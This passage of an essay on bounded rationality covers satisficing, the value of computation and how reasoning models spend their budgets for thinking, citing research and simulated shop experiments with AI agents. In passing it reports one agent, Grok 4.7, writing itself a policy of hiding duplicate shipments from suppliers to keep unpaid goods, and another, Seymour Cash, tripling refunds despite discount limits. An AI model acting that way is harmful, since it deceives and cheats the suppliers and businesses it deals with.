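Some psychologists and economists, notably Gerd Gigerenzer, recommend simple rules for large worlds. A rule that uses little information has fewer estimates to get wrong. In 2009 the economists Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared 14 sophisticated ways of dividing money among investments with dividing it equally. None of the 14 was consistently better than equal division across seven sets of data. They calculated that the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data to beat an equal split among 25 assets, because its estimates of future returns are noisy. The crude model of student reminders matched the causal forest for a similar reason.

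One of Seymour Cash's rules required a profit margin of at least 50% of the price. A shop that followed this rule would never sell a cube at a loss, and it could apply the rule without forecasting demand. If it also accepted any prepaid order that met the rule, it would have sold the Irn-Bru, which had a margin of 85%.

But a rule can also be wrong, or cover too little. Limits on discounts didn't stop Cash from tripling refunds. Grok 4.7 wrote itself a policy of hiding duplicate shipments from suppliers to keep goods it hadn't paid for. A 50% margin would be a mistake for a product that sells quickly at 40% but hardly at all at 50%.

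Defenders of expected utility can reply that a planner doesn't need a complete list of possibilities at the start. It can begin with a rough model and revise it when events don't fit, as the shop in the sandwich example does when it tests a larger order. However, the standard method of updating probabilities only moves probability between possibilities the agent has already listed. Claudius could have watched onion prices for years without raising the probability of a law it had never considered.

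A planner can partly deal with this by setting aside some probability for possibilities it hasn't considered. It can't calculate the value of a possibility it can't describe, but it may have evidence that unfamiliar contracts often have hidden problems. If there is a 2% chance of a problem that would cost $1,000, a search that always finds it is worth up to $20. This expected utility calculation would justify a simple rule to search for legal restrictions before signing any unusual contract, and the agent wouldn't have to repeat the calculation each time.

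Anthropic's required checks seem to have worked in a similar way. In the first phase, Claudius could understand an objection to its discounts and still forget its decision within days. Written procedures preserved lessons that the model didn't reliably remember. This supports simple rules for an agent with a poor memory, but an agent that remembered what it had learned might need fewer of them.

Vending-Bench gives some evidence of flexible planning, since the leading models keep looking for better prices and have to replace suppliers that go out of business. But these models could be following simple rules, such as "always ask three suppliers", and their bank balances don't show which method they used.

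Fable 5.2's suspicion shows that an agent can keep getting evidence and still revise its beliefs badly. The model interpreted a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question, but real shops have bankruptcies and complaints too. If an event is equally likely in a test and in a real shop, seeing it should not change the probability of a test. Fable 5.2 was right that it was in a test, but it still had to place orders and remember what arrived to find out which suppliers would deliver.

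## Reasoning models deciding how long to think

Over its year in the simulated shop, GPT-6 Astra made $1,087 more than GPT-6 Sol but cost $706 more to run, so computing used up about two-thirds of the extra profit. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and its user pays for every token (a word or part of a word) in those steps. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that these steps made up a median of 94.7% of the cost of the text reasoning models generated. When GPT-5.5 answered hard science questions at its "xhigh" effort setting instead of "high", their share rose from 76.7% to 85.5%, and its accuracy improved slightly. If its final answers stayed the same length, it did about 79% more thinking.

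Neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory includes this cost.

### Simon's objection

Long before Moscati, the economist Herbert Simon objected in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that there was no evidence that people facing an even slightly complex choice do the calculations expected utility theory requires.

From the middle of a chess game, the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, can be played in about 10²⁴ ways. But a player can narrow the search by considering only lines that lead to a clearly won position, then checking the opponent's replies to those. When Simon tried this on two positions, he had fewer than 100 lines to examine in each.

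Simon called this kind of search satisficing. The agent decides in advance what would be good enough and takes the first option that meets that standard. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above $15,000. The seller raises the standard if good offers are common and lowers it if they are rare.

An economist can reply that search is just another cost, so the seller should keep looking as long as the next offer is worth waiting for. Simon had worked out that version too, but he rejected it as an account of real decisions in his 1978 Nobel lecture, because the seller would have to estimate the costs and returns of further search in a situation already too complicated to optimise.

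### The value of computation

AI researchers developed the economist's reply anyway. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, trace the idea to two papers from 1968, one of them on chess programs. An agent treats each calculation as an action and asks how much it would improve the final choice:

VOC(c) = E[value of the best option after c] − value of the best option now − cost of c

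In *Learning to select computations* (2017), the agent does the calculation with the highest value of computation (VOC). When no calculation has a positive VOC, it stops calculating and acts.

Suppose an agent's best option so far is worth 10. Another option is equally likely to be worth 4 or 14, so it averages 9, and without further calculation the agent would choose the first. If a calculation shows that the second option is worth 14, the agent switches and gains 4. If it shows that the option is worth 4, the agent keeps the first and gains nothing. The calculation gains 2 on average, so it is worth doing only if the resources it uses are worth less than 2. If the second option were worth 8 or 10 instead, its average would still be 9, but the calculation would gain nothing because the agent could never do better by switching.

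An agent that looks only one calculation ahead tends to stop too early. Suppose one option is worth 10 and the other has two parts, each worth 0 or 6 with equal chance, and it takes one calculation to find out what each part is worth. After one good result, the second option is worth 6 + 3 = 9 on average, which is still below 10, so the first calculation seems useless. But after two good results it is worth 12. An agent that does the second calculation only after a good first result gains ¼ × 2 = 0.5 on average and does an average of 1.5 calculations, so it should begin if each calculation lowers the final value by less than 1/3.

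Hay and colleagues also prove that an ideal agent's average number of calculations can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the utility lost per calculation. In the first example, perfect information is worth 2, so if each calculation reduced utility by 0.1, the agent would do at most 20 calculations on average.

A particular run can still go on much longer. Suppose a familiar method succeeds half the time, and a new one succeeds either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, with equal probability. Success is worth 1, and each simulated trial of the new method subtracts 0.005. The best policy is to run trials until successes and failures differ by two, which takes 3.6 trials on average. Knowing the new method's true success rate would be worth only 1/12, but in about one run in 650 the trials subtract more than that. Continuing is still rational in those runs, because the earlier losses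 can't be recovered and the next trial is still worth the 0.005.

### The regress

The agent needed an extra calculation to find out that its original calculation was worth 2. Suppose the extra calculation lowers the agent's payoff by 0.6 and the original lowers it by 1.5. An agent that goes straight to the original calculation gains 0.5 on average, while one that first works out whether it is worthwhile loses 0.1. The agent would do better to skip the extra calculation, but it would need yet another calculation to find that out.

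Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) state the problem generally in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*. An agent that lacks the resources to maximise its utility U doesn't avoid the problem by maximising U − C, where C is a penalty for the computation used to choose, because maximising U − C also takes computation. The new problem is usually harder. For example, an agent with ten options has ten possible choices, but it could examine the options in more than 3.6 million orders.

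This rules out an agent that perfectly balances all its thinking against the resources it uses, but not rough estimates, as Ortega and colleagues acknowledge. A model that spends 20 tokens deciding whether to spend 20,000 more loses very little, even if it never checks whether those 20 were worthwhile.

### Choosing a program instead of an action

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoid the regress inside the agent by having the designer optimise the agent's program. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on its machine in its environment. A chess program that always finds the right move but takes 10⁵⁰ times too long is useless by this standard.

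Suppose parcels reach a sorting machine every two seconds. Program A takes one second per parcel and sends 90% of them to the right place. Program B takes three seconds, so it handles only two parcels in three and the rest go to the wrong place. It sorts 99% of the parcels it handles correctly, which is 66% of the total, so Program A is better. On a machine twice as fast, B would keep up with the parcels and become the better program.

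The program never has to work out whether its own calculations are worth doing. The designer still has to decide how long to look for a better program, but that search happens only once, while the program may sort millions of parcels. Russell and Subramanian prove that they can construct such programs for a simple class of machines, but in general the best program is hard to find.

Halpern and Pass (2011) give a similar theory in *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*. An agent chooses the program with the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for the computation it uses. In one of their examples, someone gets $1,000 for saying correctly whether a number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for passing. They expect many people to pass on all but simple numbers. But fewer than 4% of the numbers below 2⁴⁰ are prime, so if the number is drawn at random from that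 range, a program that always answers "not prime" makes about $925 on average with almost no computation.

Their theory also gives a value to information that only saves work. Suppose a safe has a 40-digit binary combination and contains a secret number. Learning the first 20 digits reveals nothing about the secret, so the usual calculation of the value of information assigns those digits no value. But someone who tries one combination a second would need up to about 35,000 years to open the safe without them, and up to about 12 days with them.

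Both theories still maximise expected utility. They apply it one level up, to programs instead of actions.

### Paying to depart from a default

Ortega and colleagues start with an agent that already has a default policy p₀, which gives the probability of each action before it deliberates. Deliberation shifts these probabilities towards better actions, and the agent pays for the shift. It chooses the probabilities p that maximise

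expected utility − (1/β) × the sum over all actions x of p(x) log[p(x)/p₀(x)]

The sum measures how far p has moved from p₀, and β sets the price of moving. The solution is

p(x) ∝ p₀(x)e^{βU(x)}

where ∝ means that we divide by whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Consider a customer-service agent that usually sends a stock reply:

| Action | Utility | Default | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
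| Send a stock reply | 1 | 60% | 38.9% | 1.4% |
| Ask a question | 2 | 30% | 32.1% | 5.1% |
| Investigate the complaint | 4 | 10% | 29.0% | 93.5% |

For β = 0.5, the three products p₀(x)e^{βU(x)} are 0.989, 0.815 and 0.739. Dividing each by their total, 2.544, gives the percentages in the table. Expected utility rises from 1.6 under the default to 2.19 at β = 0.5 and 3.86 at β = 2. At β = 0 the agent keeps its default, and as β grows without limit it becomes an ordinary expected utility maximiser.

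The agent can follow this policy without calculating all the probabilities. It draws actions from its default until it accepts one, accepting each action x with probability e^{β(U(x) − U*)}, where U* is the highest utility available. This takes 2.9 draws on average at β = 0.5 and 9.3 at β = 2. The method resembles satisficing, except that the agent sometimes accepts a poor option. The number of draws depends on how rare good actions are under the default, not directly on how many actions there are, so the method can work with a million options.

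However, someone has to supply β and U*, and a shift in probabilities is an imperfect measure of computing effort. The method assumes that the agent can quickly evaluate any action it draws. Suppose the agent is equally likely to choose either of two bets by default, and the right one depends on a very remote digit of π. The penalty for moving from a 50% chance of picking the right bet to certainty is only (log 2)/β, about 0.35 at β = 2, even if computing the digit would take longer than the universe has existed.

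### Betting on remote digits of π

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) addresses this kind of problem. In one example, an agent chooses between an option that pays the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1, and one that pays 0.6 for certain. The standard theory assumes logical omniscience, meaning that the agent knows every mathematical truth, so the agent should work out the digit and take the bet if it is 1. A real agent can't work out the digit. If it can't predict the digit better than a coin toss, it should presumably take the 0.6.

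Their theory covers agents that face a long series of decisions. The agent estimates the reward of each choice it makes, and it considers a set of hypotheses, simple programs that each recommend an option and promise a reward. It must meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates can't be higher on average than the rewards it gets.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall further and further short of its promises.

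Suppose that in each round the agent can bet on a new remote digit or take a guaranteed amount x. One hypothesis recommends the guaranteed amount and promises x. The agent always gets x when it follows this recommendation, so its estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. The bet pays 0.5 on average, so the agent can't keep rejecting this hypothesis either. Similar hypotheses with promises closer to 0.5 raise the estimate to at least 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. It can do this only by nearly always betting when x is below 0.5 and taking the guaranteed amount when x is above 0.5.

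Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent using an auction. The hypotheses bid for the right to decide. The winner pays the reward it predicted and collects the actual reward, so a hypothesis that predicts too much runs out of money. The agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers.

The guarantee is weak because it applies only in the limit. An agent could take the wrong option in its first million decisions and still satisfy both conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could tell an agent how best to use, for example, ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem.

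This approach departs further from expected utility than the others, because the agent doesn't start by multiplying probabilities by utilities. But the agent learns to value random and unpredictable options at their average reward, so it reaches the same answers as expected utility when it has the resources to compute them. Simon's objection is therefore a strong argument against calculating expected utility before every choice, but a much weaker one against using expected utility to judge which procedure is better.

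### When more thinking hurts

How much a language model thinks is easy to measure, because the computation a given model does is roughly proportional to the number of tokens it writes (*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, 2025).

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele et al., 2025) describes tasks on which longer reasoning made models less accurate. In one, researchers told a model that it had an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, then asked how many fruits it had. With little or no reasoning, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time. When the researchers told it to think for longer, its accuracy fell to around 85–90%. With irrelevant computer code instead of probabilities, accuracy fell to about 80%.

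DeepSeek R1 had a more dramatic result, but it is harder to interpret. The researchers let it choose how long to think, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions, accuracy was 70% for the shortest answers and 30% for the longest. This is only a correlation, and the model may write more because it is already confused. When the researchers set the thinking budget themselves, R1's accuracy didn't fall in this way. Opus 4's did, which is better evidence that the extra thinking lowered accuracy.

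Longer thinking didn't always reduce accuracy. Accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high at every reasoning length, and OpenAI's o3 did better on the version with code when it was allowed to think longer.

The fruit result violates an assumption in the theory of the value of computation. The theory assumes that an agent interprets the result of a calculation correctly and changes its choice only for a better one, so a free calculation can't lower expected utility. But Opus 4 sometimes considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractions and got the question wrong. For a model like this, a designer has to measure whether thinking helps, instead of assuming that it does and subtracting the price of the tokens.

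### Dividing a budget between questions

A harder test is to make a model decide what to think about. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families mathematics exams with 5, 10 or 20 questions. Each model could see how many points every question was worth and had one token budget for the whole exam. It could skip questions or answer them in any order. For comparison, the researchers also gave the models each question separately, with an equal share of the budget.

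| Questions | Correlation between effort and position in the exam | Correlation between effort and points | Score compared with an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.17 | 0.00 | +2.6 points |
| 10 | −0.38 | +0.04 | −0.4 points |
| 20 | −0.48 | +0.11 | −5.0 points |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and thought less and less about the later ones. In the 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower than they did when their thinking was split equally among the questions. Part of this gap may come from the distraction of having all the questions in one prompt.

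In one set of 10-question exams, 32% of the tokens were used on questions that the same model got wrong even when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone. Some of this was unavoidable, since a model may have to start a problem before it can tell that the problem is too hard. The weak response to points is harder to excuse, because the prompt gave the points for each question. When easy questions were worth the most, the two strongest models scored 16 to 19 points lower if the hard questions came first than if the easy ones did.

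Fan and colleagues also tried telling the models to plan. In the 20-question exams, this raised the share of questions that five of the models seriously attempted from 40% to 54%, but they still didn't favour the questions worth more. The researchers didn't test the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which may do better.

### Training models to stop sooner

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, built the value of computation into training. For a question x with a known answer y, the reward for a piece of reasoning z is

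log P(y | x, z) − log P(y | x) − γ × the number of tokens in z

The first two terms measure how much the reasoning raises the model's probability of giving the right answer. The researchers set γ = 0.1, so an extra token raises the score only if it multiplies that probability by more than e^0.1, or about 1.105. The model writes four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers train it on those that score above the average of the four. They mainly compared this method with STaR, which trains a model on any reasoning that reaches the right answer.

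| Method | Llama 3B: accuracy | Llama 3B: tokens | Llama 8B: accuracy | Llama 8B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 33.5% | 0 | 45.8% | 0 |
| Reasoning from examples in the prompt | 34.8% | 262 | 56.4% | 254 |
| STaR | 47.4% | 223 | 61.9% | 215 |
| Reward that includes token cost | 50.1% | 171 | 63.5% | 146 |

The new method used 23% fewer tokens than STaR in the smaller model and 32% fewer in the larger one. The gains in accuracy were within the margin of error. The smaller model also learned to use about half as many tokens on questions it could already answer without reasoning, so it hadn't just learned to write less on every question.

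But the trained model doesn't calculate the value of its thinking. Calculating the reward requires the right answer, which nobody has when a user asks a new question. Even in training, log P(y | x) is the same for all four pieces of reasoning, so it cancels when the researchers compare each score with the average. The comparison shows which pieces of reasoning are better than others, but not whether any is better than answering immediately. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) similarly notes that the method improves a model's existing reasoning without adding a separate ability to monitor it.

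Other methods also save tokens. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that penalising unnecessary thinking gave a peak accuracy of 77.1% with 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, compared with 76.5% without the penalty. In *CoT2-Meta* (2026), a controller decides how to allocate a fixed budget while the model reasons. This method was more accurate than two methods that search through many lines of reasoning, and used fewer tokens.

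In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) come closer to estimating a value. They train a model to predict how much reasoning a problem will take and to decide whether the problem is worth attempting, then train it further under a strict budget for several problems. In mathematics, the trained model scored up to 417% higher than the best alternative built on the same base model. This is a relative gain, which could mean a rise from 2 points to about 10. The model has to take the problems in a fixed order.

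Russell and Subramanian judge whole programs because a good habit of when to stop thinking can be as useful as calculating the value of more thought, and it takes less computation. The two differ when conditions change. If the price of tokens rose tenfold, an agent that estimated the value of thinking could adjust immediately, but a model that had learned its habits at the old price would probably need retraining. Fan and colleagues tested something similar by changing the points for the same questions, and their models hardly responded.

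### Human biases as savings

If thinking takes effort, some human biases may be sensible ways to avoid it. Halpern and Pass explain several biases this way. Suppose Ann and Bob are following a trial and, to save effort, each stops listening once the reports on one side outnumber those on the other by two. Ann has already heard one report that the defendant is guilty, and Bob has heard one that the defendant is innocent. The next three reports are "guilty", "innocent" and "innocent". Ann stops after the first and believes the defendant is guilty. Bob listens to all three and believes the defendant is innocent. They end up further apart, although the same three reports were available to both and both followed the same reasonable rule.

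They explain attachment to the status quo in a similar way. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, older professors who already had a plan chose the new ones much less often than new professors did. Comparing plans takes time, so someone who is fairly happy with their current plan may reasonably not bother.

These examples show that the effort of thinking could produce such biases, but they don't show that it does. A theorist who can choose how much effort each mental step takes after seeing the behaviour can fit the explanation to many different behaviours. Simon suspected that people's shortcuts may not be the best available, even given their limited abilities. Some biases also seem too easy to avoid for this explanation to work. In the disease problem, one subtraction shows that 400 deaths among 600 people means 200 survivors, but the wording still changes many people's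 choices.

Where a human bias is an efficient shortcut, that is a reason not to copy it into a machine. A shortcut is efficient only for an agent with particular limits, and software that can compare forty health plans in a few seconds doesn't need to keep the current one by default. It needs shortcuts that suit its own limits, but training doesn't guarantee good ones. The models that used most of their thinking budget on the first exam questions would have done better to divide it equally.

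The explanation also affects what an assistant should infer about its user. If a professor keeps an old health plan because comparing the alternatives would take an afternoon, the choice shows that they value the afternoon, but it doesn't show that they prefer the plan. The assistant should do the comparison for them. If the professor still refuses a better plan after seeing the results, the assistant has learned something about their preferences.
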